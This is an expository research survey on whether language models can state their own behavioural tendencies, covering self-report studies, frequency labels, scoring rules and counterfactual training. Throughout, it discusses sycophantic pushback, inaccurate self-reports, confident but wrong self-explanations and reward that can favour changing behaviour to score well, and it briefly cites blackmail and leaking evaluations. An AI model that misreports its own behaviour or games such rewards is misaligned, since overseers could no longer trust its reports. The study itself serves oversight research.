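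Guardedness is the most informative case, because people rated it most reliably. Models' self-reported guardedness correlated with those ratings at −0.14. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it far below the average model in guardedness, but people rated it slightly above average. Llama 4 Maverick reported being slightly less guarded than average, but people rated it much more guarded.

Verbosity was a partial exception, with a correlation of 0.40 between self-reports and human ratings, although the interval around it includes zero. Self-reports of verbosity hardly predicted the number of words a model wrote (0.12), and they seem to have matched people's impression of unrequested additions better than length. The human ratings cover only 12 replies per model on average. With so few replies and only 25 models, the figure for any single trait is uncertain, and the average across traits is better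 supported.

Self-reported responsiveness had a correlation of 0.53 with the language models' ratings but 0.18 with the human ratings. The difference is statistically significant only in a single uncorrected test, so it may not hold up. If it does, a developer who checks self-reports during training only against ratings from other language models could reward self-descriptions that don't match how people see the model.

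### From statements to scenarios

Taubenfeld and colleagues tied self-reports to behaviour more closely. They took statements from established questionnaires on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness, and rewrote them as 155 statements about advice, such as "I recommend that a person should be future oriented." They based the advice scenarios described earlier on these statements, so they could compare how strongly each model agreed with a statement, on a scale from 1 to 7, with what it recommended. They compared only scenarios on which people disagreed, because a clear social norm could lead a model to act against its usual tendency.

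All 25 models rated their own impulsiveness in the lower half of the scale, but most recommended the impulsive option in more than half of the scenarios. In one scenario outside this comparison, a user has five minutes to book a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked her savings or work schedule. All ten human raters preferred waiting, while Grok 4 advised booking.

The two midpoints aren't equivalent, though. A model that mildly disagrees with statements in favour of acting on impulse can recommend the spontaneous option in 55% of a set of dilemmas that divide people evenly without contradicting itself. The researchers put that set together, and the statement isn't about it. The self-reports also often ranked the models in the wrong order, which is stronger evidence against them. Within single models, too, stronger agreement with a statement went with less of the matching behaviour for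 several traits. In a summary on the Google Research website, Taubenfeld and colleagues say the result indicates "potential limitations" of self-reports and that settling the wider debate was beyond the scope of their work.

Song and colleagues compared models' self-reports with the profiles they had measured. For each of the 23 aspects of behaviour, 14 models chose the option that best described what they typically do. Every model answered each question ten times, with the options reordered each time. A model's most frequent choice matched its most common measured behaviour on 50.9% of the aspects, compared with 33.3% expected from random choice. GPT-5.6 Terra did best, with 69.6%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did worst, with 34.8%.

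This is the most favourable of the self-report results, but random choice is a weak baseline. Models behave alike on many of these aspects, with an average profile similarity of 0.80 on a scale where 1 means identical. Naming the usual behaviour of AI agents would therefore probably also score much better than a third. Without that comparison, we can't tell from the 50.9% whether the models described themselves or AI agents in general.

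### Asking in the same conversation

The compatibility principle suggests that broad questions are part of the problem. A 2026 study of 11 frontier models on four behavioural tasks examined this with two kinds of questionnaire. One measured the Big Five, broad personality traits such as extraversion and agreeableness. The other asked about the intention to do one specific thing, following the theory of planned behaviour, which Icek Ajzen developed after his work on compatibility.

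When the questions and the task were in the same conversation, answers to the specific questions predicted behaviour about as well as they do in people, but Big Five scores didn't. When the task came in a separate conversation, self-reports still agreed with behaviour only where it depended little on the immediate prompt, as with implicit biases from training. The agreement broke down for sycophancy, which depends heavily on what the user has just written. Giving the models a persona made their self-reports more consistent between conversations but didn't make their behaviour match those reports.

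When a model's self-report matches its behaviour later in the same conversation, the match is hard to interpret as self-knowledge, because the report is part of the context and may influence the behaviour. If a pharmacist asks the assistant whether it will stand by its answers when challenged, and it says yes, it may then stand by them partly because it said so. That influence would be absent with a pharmacist who never asked. A developer who wants to label the model's general behaviour therefore needs to measure it in conversations that don't contain the self-report.

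### Predicting a single reply

The strongest positive evidence is older and concerns single replies. In 2024, Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models to predict features of their own output, such as whether a reply would favour a short-term or a long-term option. They also trained a second model on records of the first model's behaviour. The second model predicted the first less accurately than the first predicted itself, which suggests that the first had useful information about itself that was not in the records. The first model also continued to predict itself accurately after the researchers changed its behaviour. They took these results as evidence of introspection, but they had no success on more complex tasks or on tasks unlike those used in training.

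Blandfort and Pawar question the comparison, because the second model learned from a limited number of records and might have done better with more. But they reproduced the improvement itself in Llama-3.3-70B and three other models. Accuracy on single replies to new kinds of prompts rose by 9 to 36 percentage points, to between 64.7% and 73.6%. Always naming the most common answer would have scored about 40%. In all four models, the correlation between general self-reports and measured behaviour changed by at most 0.07.

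A second kind of positive evidence comes from Mayne and colleagues, who found that models' explanations helped other models predict related answers. Each explanation follows an actual answer and concerns a closely related case, so it covers less than a statement about a tendency. Nearly all of the benefit remained when the explanation came from an unrelated model. This comparison serves the same purpose as the question about AI agents in general, and the result is similar.

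### One reply and a tendency

It may seem odd that a model can learn to predict its replies one at a time and still be unable to describe its tendencies, since a tendency is made up of replies. Suppose the pushback model's behaviour is fixed for each question, and it can predict correctly three times out of four whether it will give way, with errors equally likely in both directions. If its true rate in a condition is $r$, it will predict giving way on a share of questions equal to

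$$0.75r + 0.25(1-r) = 0.25 + 0.5r$$

Averaged over many questions, the model's predictions for the three conditions would be 27.5%, 40% and 52.5%, where the true rates are 5%, 30% and 55%. The predicted rates are wrong, but their correlation with the true rates is 1. A model that is moderately good at predicting single replies would therefore get an excellent score on Blandfort and Pawar's main measure.

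The researchers gave models this opportunity by showing them the exact questions. The models made a separate prediction for each question, and averaging these predictions gave the +0.24 in the table. Training on single replies didn't change the correlation much either. For Llama-3.3-70B, it rose from +0.45 to +0.50 on the evaluations included in that test, and for two of the other three models it fell slightly.

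The positive and negative results are therefore compatible, but the gap between them is wider than the arithmetic requires. The models learned to predict features such as the second word of their reply to a prompt, but not whether they would change an answer two turns later, after an objection. Learning to predict one feature of a reply evidently doesn't enable a model to predict every other feature, and a benchmark of single replies can't replace a test of the behaviour that matters.

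Blandfort and Pawar hypothesize that when a model processes a prompt, its internal activity already contains the features of its coming reply, so training only has to connect that activity to an answer. But the activity for any one prompt doesn't contain a rate across many situations. The tendency lies in how the model's parameters respond to thousands of different inputs, though the model has no record of those responses. On this account, training could teach it a rate only as a fact to remember, such as "on questions like these, about 30%".

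An experiment could help show whether models are able to estimate their own tendencies but don't do so. A model could write out its full response to each test question, including its reaction to the objection, and only then state whether it had given way. If its predictions became accurate, the model would already have had the means to estimate its tendencies but not used them. If they stayed poor, even rehearsing the situation wouldn't be enough, and a developer would have to measure the rates and give them to the model.

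## How can a model be trained to state how often it does something?

Even if models can't estimate their own tendencies, developers can measure a tendency and train the model to report the result. The training label is then a *frequency target*, a statement of how often the model does something, based on its measured behaviour. For example, the pushback model would learn to say, when asked, that it abandons a correct answer about 30% of the time when a user who claims expertise pushes back. Measuring the rate takes some care, but the harder problem is that the training can change the behaviour, so a label that was accurate at the start may be wrong by the end.

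### From conversations to a label

The developer starts with a family of prompts, in this example factual questions followed by an objection from a user who claims expertise. She runs the model on many questions, at the temperature users will get, and sends the objection each time the first answer is correct. If the model gets three quarters of the questions right, she needs about 533 questions to collect 400 objections. A grader then marks whether the model kept or abandoned its correct answer. A few lines of code can do this for multiple-choice questions, while free text usually needs another language model. The share marked "abandoned" is the rate for that family of prompts only, so the developer pairs it with a question about the same family to make a training example.

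A description in words isn't enough to determine a rate, as the stand-in scenarios showed. In their fine-tuning experiments, Blandfort and Pawar show the model several example questions of one kind, without naming the kind, and ask in how many of 100 questions like these it would answer "Yes". The label is the model's own measured rate, for example 83. For a new kind of question, the model has to work out what the examples have in common.

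### How many conversations a label needs

For a true rate $r$ and $n$ independent conversations, the standard error of the measured rate is $\sqrt{r(1-r)/n}$. The table applies this formula to the pushback model's 5% rate in the plain condition.

| Conversations | Standard error | Chance of seeing no lapse at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4.9 points | 36% |
| 100 | 2.2 points | 0.6% |
| 400 | 1.1 points | practically zero |

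If a model does something in 5% of conversations, a label estimated from 20 conversations has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. More than a third of such labels would be 0%, and about a quarter would be 10% or higher.

A count of zero doesn't justify the label "never". If the true rate is $r$, the chance of seeing no lapse in $n$ conversations is $(1-r)^n$. It falls to 5% when $r$ is about $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. After no lapses in 20 conversations, a true rate of up to about 15% is still plausible, and after none in 400, up to about 0.75%. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 had no lapses in Blandfort and Pawar's blackmail and leaking scenarios, but each condition had only 20 runs, so a rate of up to about 14% in any one condition is still plausible. The bound drops to about 0.6% only if all 480 runs share a single rate.

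Asking many different questions once each gives a more precise estimate of the overall rate than asking a few questions many times. Suppose, as before, that the model gives way 95% of the time on about 28% of questions and 5% of the time on the rest, for an overall rate of 30%. With 400 different questions asked once each, the standard error is 2.3 points. With 20 questions asked 20 times each, it is 9.1 points, because the result depends heavily on which 20 questions the developer picked.

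Sampling more conversations doesn't correct a grader's mistakes; it only makes the developer more confident in the wrong figure. In Diep's study of personas, the grading model disagreed with the hand labels in 9 of 200 cases. If a grader misjudged 4.5% of the answers a model kept under pushback and 4.5% of those it abandoned, a true abandonment rate of 5% would be measured as about 9%. The developer can correct for this by grading a few hundred conversations by hand to estimate both error rates.

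### What happens if the label is the likeliest answer

Running each prompt once at temperature 0 and using the result as the label takes much less compute than sampling each prompt many times. Binder and colleagues made their 30,000 training examples this way. The method suits questions such as whether an output will be odd or even, as long as the output rarely varies.

Labelling each question with the model's most likely behaviour doesn't suit a tendency with a large random part. If the pushback model has a 30% chance of abandoning each answer when the user claims expertise, its most likely behaviour is always to keep the answer. Every label will be "no", and the model will learn to say that it never gives way to such users. Under the warm prompt, where the chance is 55%, every label will be "yes". The labels therefore turn rates of 5%, 30% and 55% into 0%, 0% and 100%.

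How much this matters depends on where the variation comes from. If the model nearly always gives way on 28% of questions and hardly ever on the rest, single runs at temperature 0 will produce "yes" labels for 28% of questions, and the average label will be close to the true rate.

Binder and colleagues also found that a model can recover some of the information that such labels leave out. For each of 1,000 prompts not used in training, they sampled 20 replies at temperature 1 and 20 of the model's predictions about itself. On one test, which asked for the second character of the reply, training reduced Llama 70B's average gap between predicted and actual probabilities from 23.0 to 8.7 percentage points. When they trained GPT-4o on the same records of Llama's behaviour, its gap was 21.3 points. Llama's gains were smaller on other properties. A user would have to ask the same question many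 times and count the answers to get this information, so it is simpler to train the model to state a number.

### Scores that reward the true rate

A developer can also train the model without first measuring how often it abandons its answers. The model states a probability $q$ that it will abandon its answer, the conversation runs, and the developer scores $q$ against the outcome, which is 1 if the model abandoned its answer and 0 if it didn't. This works only with some scoring rules.

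The *Brier score* is the squared difference between $q$ and the outcome, so lower is better. If the true rate is $r$, the expected score is

$$r(1-q)^2 + (1-r)q^2 = (q-r)^2 + r(1-r)$$

The second term doesn't depend on the report. The first is zero only when $q=r$, so the model does best on average by stating the true rate.

The *log score* is $-\ln q$ when the model gives way and $-\ln(1-q)$ when it doesn't. Its expected value is $-r\ln q-(1-r)\ln(1-q)$. Setting the derivative to zero gives $r/q=(1-r)/(1-q)$, which again holds only at $q=r$.

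Both are proper scoring rules. The absolute difference between $q$ and the outcome is not. Its expected value is $r+q(1-2r)$, a straight line in $q$, so the best report is 0% for any rate below 50% and 100% for any rate above it. Taking the most likely answer produces the same distortion.

The table scores five ways in which the pushback model might report its rates in the three conditions, weighted equally.

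| Reported rates (plain, expertise, warm) | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 5%, 30%, 55% (the true rates) | 0.168 | 0.499 |
| 2.5%, 15%, 27.5% (half the true rates) | 0.201 | 0.582 |
| 30%, 30%, 30% | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 0%, 0%, 100% | 0.267 | infinite |
| 0%, 0%, 0% | 0.300 | infinite |

Reporting the average in every setting makes the Brier score 0.042 worse than reporting the three separate rates. This difference equals the variance between settings calculated earlier. The remaining 0.168 is noise, which no report can remove. A model that reports half its true rate in each setting still scores slightly better than one that reports the correct average everywhere, although users would trust the first model too much in every setting.

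The Brier and log scores differ most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model leaks a secret in 1% of conversations and reports 0.1%. The error adds 0.00008 to its expected Brier score, which is too little to have much effect on training. It adds 0.014 to the expected log score, which would be 0.056 if the report were accurate. The log score therefore suits rare failures better, but the penalty is infinite if the model reports 0% and then lapses even once, so developers have to cap the penalty or rule out reports of exactly 0% and 100%.

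Ordinary fine-tuning on written labels doesn't use either score. It raises the probability of the label's exact text, so if the label is 30, a reply of 29 gets no more credit than a reply of 90. Noise from small samples also affects the reports. Suppose the true rate is 5% and each label comes from ten conversations. About 60% of the labels will be 0%, so a model that has learned the mixture of labels and always gives its most likely reply will report 0%. Averaging many sampled replies would recover the 5%.

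### Three kinds of label from the same record

Blandfort and Pawar tried three kinds of label on four families of models. Their training questions came from yes/no tests that Anthropic built with a language model, covering 151 categories of behaviour. None of the nine evaluations described earlier uses these questions.

They scored what they call the *acquiescence gap*, which is how much more often a model affirms a behaviour on questions where "Yes" affirms it than on questions where "No" does. A model that affirms a behaviour 80% of the time on the first kind of question and 60% on the second has a gap of 20 points. Different models affirm a given behaviour at similar rates, but their gaps differ a good deal and barely correlate, so a model can't predict its own gap from knowledge of assistants in general.

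The first kind of label is the absolute rate, such as 83 out of 100. The second is the difference between the model's rate and the average rate of other models on the same questions, such as −17. Blandfort and Pawar introduced the second kind because much of any rate is common to all models, so a model trained on absolute rates can get most labels nearly right without learning anything about itself. The difference leaves out this common part, but it is harder to measure. If the pushback model abandons 30% of its answers and other models average 23%, the label is +7, but the standard error after 100 conversations is 4.6 points.

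The third kind of label, which follows Binder and colleagues' method, is a property of one reply, such as its second word. The researchers got these labels by running the model and used 30,000 of them.

Training on absolute rates worked well for the quantity being trained. The table shows the correlation between predicted and measured gaps in 40 categories held out of training. Measurement noise limits this correlation to about 0.98.

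| Model | Before training, own gap | After training, own new gap | After training, gap before training | Change in the gap itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 27 points |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 12 points |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 5 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 4 points |

These gains hardly carried over to other behaviour. On demographic bias, the correlation between self-reports and measured rates rose by 0.22 for Llama and 0.41 for Gemma. But training had also made each model behave more like other models, so the others' average behaviour predicted its rates better too, by 0.13 for Llama and 0.12 for Gemma. Because this prediction uses no self-reports, Blandfort and Pawar subtract the improvement and credit only the rest to self-knowledge. That leaves 0.09 for Llama, 0.29 for Gemma, 0.07 for Qwen and 0.14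 for DeepSeek.

DeepSeek's corrected gain of 0.14 shows a weakness of this correction. The model's self-reports improved by only 0.04, and most of the gain came from the other models' average becoming a worse predictor. When the labels gave the difference from other models, the corrected gain rose to 0.40 for Gemma and stayed at 0.11 for Llama, but was −0.04 for DeepSeek.

After training on absolute rates, reports about pushback itself got worse in Gemma (the correlation went from −0.11 to −0.34) and Llama (0.00 to −0.24) but better in DeepSeek (+0.06 to +0.29). Llama did better after training on differences, at +0.33. The researchers had used these same conditions to choose their methods, and with so few models the figures could easily be noise. A developer has no reason, based on these figures, to expect that a model trained to report how often it says "Yes" will also learn to report how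 often it gives in to pushback.

### Learning about one answer at a time

As described earlier, training on labels about single replies made Llama-3.3-70B much better at predicting single replies but barely improved its general self-reports. Other models followed the same pattern. A smaller Qwen model's accuracy on single replies rose from 34.2% to 70.2%, while its self-report score rose from +0.13 to +0.20. Gemma's self-reports got slightly worse.

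The training in those tests had little to do with the behaviour, but a 2024 study by Binder and colleagues did train on replies to pushback. They trained Llama 70B to predict whether it would switch its answer when asked "Are you sure?", and it was right 74.5% of the time on new datasets, compared with 50% for always guessing the most common outcome. A developer could average such predictions to estimate how often the model switches. But GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama's switching slightly better, at 76.5%. The skill therefore came from the records, and another model could learn it equally well.

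Blandfort and Pawar conclude that training a model to report its behaviour at one level of generality improves its reports at that level only. This fits their conjecture that training can draw on a model's internal activity to teach it to predict a single reply, but can teach it how often it does something across many situations only as a memorised fact.

They propose three tests that need no access to the model's internals. The first compares a single estimate, made with all the questions in view, with the average of separate estimates for each question. The average should be more accurate if the model has trouble combining estimates across questions. The second is the rehearsal experiment suggested earlier. The third checks whether training a model to state rates also makes it better at predicting single replies, and vice versa. For open models, researchers could also look for the rate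 in the model's internal activity, to tell whether the model lacks the information or has it but doesn't report it.

### When the training moves the behaviour

Llama's acquiescence gap changed by about 27 points during training that was meant only to teach the model to describe that gap. Blandfort and Pawar suggest this may be because the description and the behaviour depend on the same parameters, so an update to one can easily disturb the other. Because of this *behaviour drift*, a developer has to measure the behaviour again after training instead of scoring the tuned model against its original labels.

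In the four models above, the predictions' correlations with the old and new behaviour differed more where the drift was larger, by about 0.20 for Llama and less than 0.01 for Gemma and DeepSeek. Blandfort and Pawar write that the tuned Llama partly describes the model it used to be, but in their table Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour. Only Qwen shows the pattern they describe. The general warning about drift still holds, but the table is weak evidence that the models were reporting out-of-date facts.

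A model's predictions of its single replies can change when its behaviour changes. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o to predict its own replies, then fine-tuned it on 1,000 replies by another model. On prompts where this changed its replies, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7%. If the conjecture about memorised rates is right, a reported rate such as "about 30%" would stay the same after a change in behaviour until somebody retrained the model to report a new one.

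One remedy is to repeat the cycle. In the earlier example, training a model to report its rate of 30% lowers the rate to 20%. The developer goes back to the original model, trains it with the label 20%, and measures again. If the new rate is 19%, she uses 19% next time. In this invented case, the label and the behaviour settle just below 19%. Blandfort and Pawar use the term "fixed point" for a point where the model's report matches its behaviour, and they say that Gemma nearly reached one after a single round. The procedure settles only if changing the label changes the behaviour by a smaller amount. It also multiplies the amount of testing.

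Scoring probabilities during reinforcement learning can also reward the model for becoming more predictable. The best expected Brier score for a behaviour that occurs at rate $r$ is $r(1-r)$, which is 0.21 for a rate of 30% and zero for a rate of 0% or 100%. If the same training can alter both the reports and the behaviour, the model can improve its score by changing its behaviour, for example by always giving way. Scoring the reports against conversations recorded beforehand removes this reward, but the behaviour can still drift because it shares parameters with the reports. To check whether their training had simply made the replies more predictable, Binder and colleagues chose test prompts on which the replies were about equally varied before and after training, and their results held.

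### Scoring a report against the model's own samples

Pres and colleagues train without any labels from outside the model. Their method, Self-CTRL, samples a behaviour $y$ in reply to an ordinary prompt $x$ and, separately, an explanation $y_{\text{meta}}$ in reply to a question $x_{\text{meta}}$ about prompts of that kind. A consistency function $\phi$ scores how well the explanation predicts the behaviour. Training then minimises

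$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{y,\,y_{\text{meta}}}\big[\phi(y_{\text{meta}}, y;\, x_{\text{meta}}, x)\big]$$

where the average runs over independent samples of the two. Because the model writes each output without seeing the other, it can't simply make its behaviour agree with a statement earlier in the same conversation. To teach accurate reports, the researchers use explanation training, which updates only the explanations.

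The experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own name and a probability of heads between 10% and 90%. Ordinary fine-tuning first taught the model to write runs of flips for all the coins and to state the probability for 50 of them. Self-CTRL then rewarded the model for accurate statements about 40 of the remaining coins, with accuracy judged only against the model's own flips. This stage left out the last ten coins.

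Here $\phi$ is the log-likelihood of the flips under the stated probability. If seven of ten flips are heads, a report of 70% scores −6.1, a report of 50% scores −6.9 and a report of 90% scores −7.6. This is the log score summed over the flips with its sign reversed, so on average the true rate gets the highest reward.

$R^2$ measures how accurate the stated probabilities are. It is 1 if they are all right, 0 if they are no better than giving the average coin's probability each time, and negative if they are worse. Measured against the model's own flips, $R^2$ rose from −0.23 to 0.65 on the 40 coins and from 0.24 to 0.64 on the ten held-out coins. A comparison model that had learned the true probabilities of the 40 coins directly reached 0.62 on the held-out ones, so training on the model's own samples worked about as well.

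The held-out result comes from only ten coins, and the remaining errors are sizeable. Since the probabilities are spread evenly from 10% to 90%, an $R^2$ of 0.64 corresponds to a typical error of about 15 points, down from about 22. With an error that size, the pushback model's 30% rate under claimed expertise could be reported as 15% or 45%.

The coins are also an easier case than pushback, because when the model is about to write a flip, its probability for heads is already in the scores from which the software samples. On Blandfort and Pawar's conjecture, training can connect this kind of information to an answer. The rate at which a model gives in across hundreds of chemistry questions doesn't appear in any single step. The coin result therefore doesn't refute the conjecture, and an equivalent experiment with pushback rates would test it better.

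In their general method, Pres and colleagues score candidate explanations against the model's most probable reply. For a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, the most probable run of flips is all heads, so applying this rule literally would reward a report of 100% heads. They mention that averaging over all pairs of sampled explanations and behaviours would better capture the whole distribution.

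They also expect the method to miss rare behaviour, since it can reward only what appears among the samples. A lapse that occurs once in 1,000 conversations will be absent from about 94% of batches of 64, and in those batches "never" is the best-scoring report. A stated rate such as 30% does have the advantage of being more specific than a vague description in words. In a separate experiment on refusing requests, the models tended to settle on statements such as "be safe", which fit almost any behaviour.

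### Distributions that models state but don't sample from

Asking a model for the distribution of its answers can give a different result from sampling its answers and counting them. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked GPT-4o to choose option A with probability 70% and option B with probability 30%. It chose A in all 200 separate calls, but when asked to describe the distribution, it correctly gave 70% and 30%.

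Across five such tasks, they measured the error as *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities and runs from 0 to 1. Asking for one choice per call gave an average error of 0.52, and six changes to the prompt, including step-by-step reasoning, reduced it to 0.43 at best. Asking for the whole distribution in one call gave an error of 0.03. Raising the temperature can't correct the choices, because on some tasks the model favoured its top option so strongly that restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, and OpenAI allows at most 2.

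The correct distribution was in the prompt, so describing it required no self-knowledge. GPT-4o picks A every time, so "70% A" would be wrong by 30 points as a report of its own behaviour. The researchers' work with opinion surveys shows the same gap between what the model describes and what it does. When GPT-4o played one survey respondent and answered one question 50 times, it gave the same answer every time in 57% of cases. Its direct estimate of how the American public would answer was much closer to the real results than the pooled answers of 100 simulated people (an error of 0.22 compared with 0.46), so it described the public fairly accurately but not its own choices.

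Post-training seems to widen this gap. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Mistral and Qwen sampled less accurately than their base models. In the OLMo-2 family, whose developers have released every stage, the average error rose from 0.24 for the base model to 0.32 after supervised fine-tuning, then to 0.41 and 0.44 after two further stages. Further training on code, without instructions, did not increase the error. This suggests measuring the rates used as frequency targets after all other training, because a rate measured on an earlier version may no longer apply.

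A developer who checks only that a model repeats the same figure will learn little about whether the figure is right. Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, asked nine open models to give the probability that a described traveller would choose each of 300 airports. Each model's top choices settled quickly when the researchers repeated the question, but different models gave very different distributions. Even Llama models of different sizes rarely agreed on the five likeliest airports. Blandfort and Pawar found that self-reports were also stable, with correlations between 0.8 and 0.95 across repeated answers, but hardly predicted behaviour.

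### Training the behaviour to fit the statement

The opposite approach is to train the model's sampling and leave its statements unchanged. Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) did this in *Sample What You Say* with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a very small model. Given a coin with a 0.5% chance of heads, the model assigned heads a probability of 67.8%. It correctly named the type of distribution and its parameters in most tests, but the probabilities it wrote out for individual outcomes were as inaccurate as its draws.

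The training signal is the interesting part, because no single draw from a distribution is right or wrong. Only a group of draws can show whether an outcome comes up too often. But if every draw in the group gets the same score, the usual method of comparing each draw with the group's average leaves nothing to learn from. Arabi and colleagues therefore reward draw $i$, with outcome $x_i$, by

$$A_i = 2\big(q(x_i) - \hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)\big)$$

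where $q$ is the stated probability of that outcome and $\hat{p}_{-i}$ is its share among the other draws. Suppose the coin should come up heads 30% of the time, and 45 of 64 draws are heads. Each draw of heads gets about −0.80 and each draw of tails about +0.83, so the model learns to write tails more often.

On 100 targets from types of distribution that were not used in training, training with the new reward removed 36% of the error beyond what a perfect sampler would show by chance. Choosing the best temperature separately for each target removed 19%. Direct training on the stated probabilities removed 31%, but accuracy on a broad knowledge test fell by about 10 percentage points and the score on an instruction-following test fell by 23. With the new reward, neither score changed by more than two points. In a second experiment, on survey opinions and draws from an urn, the method removed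 between 80% and 92% of the error on new prompts of the same kinds, and the knowledge test score fell by two points.

Training a model's behaviour to match its stated distribution is useful when the developer wants that distribution, as with simulated survey respondents. When the behaviour is a fault, the effect depends on what the model reports before training. If the pushback model reports that it abandons 5% of its correct answers under the warm prompt, where the true rate is 55%, training it to match its report would make it more reliable. If it reports 30% in the plain condition, where the true rate is 5%, the same training would teach it to abandon six times as many correct answers as it does now.

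## How can a model be trained to state when its behaviour changes?

A user who knows how often a model does something still may not know which details of her conversation affect it. To find out, developers can run the model on a prompt, change one feature of the prompt, run the model again and note whether its behaviour changed. They then train the model to predict the result. The edited prompt is a *counterfactual*, and the training label is a *counterfactual target*.

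In the pushback example, a pharmacist mentions her profession and disputes a correct dose. The developer deletes only the mention of her profession from the conversation, then trains the model to answer questions such as "Would you have been less likely to back down if the user hadn't claimed expertise?" The correct answer is yes, because the model backs down 30% of the time with the mention and 5% of the time without it.

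A single pair of runs would usually miss this difference, because the model would behave the same way in both about 68% of the time, mostly by keeping its answer both times. The developer therefore has to sample many replies to each version and compare how often the model keeps its answer.

### Labels from realistic prompts

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) automated this experiment in *Would This Change Your Answer?*. They sampled several replies to each of thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations. Claude Opus 4.6 read the replies, flagged unexpected behaviour and wrote a yes/no question to check whether a single reply shows that behaviour. An agent based on the same model then edited the prompt in several ways and sampled new replies, and another model used the question to count how often the behaviour occurred.

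In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain code containing a function that returns random numbers. The function's inputs were named "max" and "min", and Gemma described the range of possible outputs wrongly in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b" without changing the arithmetic, Gemma made the error in only 1 of 30 replies.

The training question is whether an edit would change the rate of the behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. Karvonen and colleagues label the answer "Yes" if the measured rate moved by 50 points or more and "No" if it moved by 15 or less, and they leave out everything in between. The "No" labels come from edits that the agent had thought worth testing, so the model can't get them right just by rejecting implausible causes. The table applies the same rules to the pushback model.

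| Conversation | Edit | Rate before and after | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm system prompt | Delete the request for warmth | 55%, 5% | Yes |
| User claims expertise | Delete the claim | 30%, 5% | Left out |
| User claims expertise | Change the user's first name (assumed to have no effect) | 30%, 30% | No |

Wide cut-offs are sensible because the training labels rest on only ten replies per prompt. An edit with no effect on a behaviour that occurs half the time would still appear to change its rate by 50 points or more about 4% of the time. But wide cut-offs also exclude the middle row. Even if the developer kept it, the correct answer to a question about a 30-point change would be "No", although claiming expertise makes the model six times as likely to give way. To teach a model about effects of this size, she would need more replies per prompt and a question that asks for both rates.

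The researchers trained Qwen3-8B, a small model, on about 37,000 such questions, and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B, which ran the experiments on itself, on about 40,000. Each question followed the model's own reply. Both models became much better at predicting the effects of edits in new conversations, including some from an automated tool, not used in training, that puts models into risky scenarios. They did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversations without any training on these models.

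### A separate test with planted hints

Most earlier studies of this kind put a known hint in the prompt and check whether the model's answer depends on it. Karvonen and colleagues used two such tests to see whether their training carried over. In one, the user asked the model who was at fault in a personal dispute and included their own opinion. In the other, the model answered exam questions that came with a hint, such as a professor's supposed answer. The model had agreed with the hint in every case, but in half of them it would have given the same answer without it. The table shows how often each model answered "Yes" when asked whether removing the hint would change its answer.

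| Model answering | Disputes: hint mattered | Disputes: hint made no difference | Exam: hint mattered | Exam: hint made no difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 82% | 9% | 83% | 53% |
| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3-8B | 67% | 12% | 75% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, before training | 0% | 0% | 19% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-397B, after training | 11% | 0% | 45% | 1% |
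| Opus 4.8, about Qwen3.5-397B | 32% | 3% | 62% | 3% |

The training carried over, but unevenly. The small model's accuracy on the disputes rose from 50% to 86.5%, compared with 77.5% for Opus. On the exam questions it reached only 65%, because it still attributed its answers to the hint in about half of the cases where the hint had made no difference.

The large model has the opposite fault. In the disputes, it recognised the user's influence in only 11% of the cases where there was one, so nearly half of its "No" answers were wrong. A user who asked whether her opinion had swayed the verdict would learn very little from a "No". The probabilities behind the model's one-word answers distinguished cases with influence from cases without it better than the answers did, so a developer who can read those probabilities might get better results by setting her own cut-off.

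Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and a Llama model of similar size on the same records of Qwen's behaviour, then did the same with records of Llama's. Neither model did better on records of its own behaviour than the other model did, so the results don't show that either has special knowledge of itself. They cite a study that did find such an advantage with the same two models on planted hints, and they suggest that a broader task may need more data before the advantage appears. Users can benefit from a correct answer either way, but an auditor could get answers of similar quality from a strong outside model without training anything.

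### Naming the condition without being asked about it

In all these tests, the question names the condition, and the model only has to judge whether that condition changes its behaviour. If a pharmacist asks "When do you change your answers?", the model has to identify the condition itself.

Karvonen and colleagues also trained models for this harder task. They asked the model why it had behaved as it did and trained it to answer with a short report listing the causes, the edits that supported them and the explanations that the experiments had ruled out. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost never mentioned the user's opinion in the dispute test. After training, it cited the opinion as a cause in 84% of the cases where the opinion had mattered and 82% of the cases where it hadn't, so it had learned to name a likely cause but not to tell when that cause had mattered. The large model did better,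 at 61% and 31%.

On new conversations, the trained models' explanations helped weak outside models predict the effects of edits, but made strong ones less accurate than they were with no explanation. The explanations were specific and confident but often wrong.

### Rules for refusing requests

Pres and colleagues used Self-CTRL, the method from the coin experiment, in a narrower area, to train Llama-3.1-8B to state when it would refuse or answer sensitive requests. For a category such as requests that involve personal information, the model had to state in two or three sentences what it would and would not write, and under which conditions.

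There is no formula for how well a rule in ordinary language fits a reply, so a jury of eight copies of the same model, each with different instructions, scored the fit. Four were told to judge from the standpoint of a particular moral theory, such as utilitarianism, and the other four were each told to reject one of those theories. Every juror gave a probability that the reply complied with the rule, and the average was the reward. Jurors with opposed outlooks will read a vague rule differently, which will lower the average, so this reward should favour precise rules.

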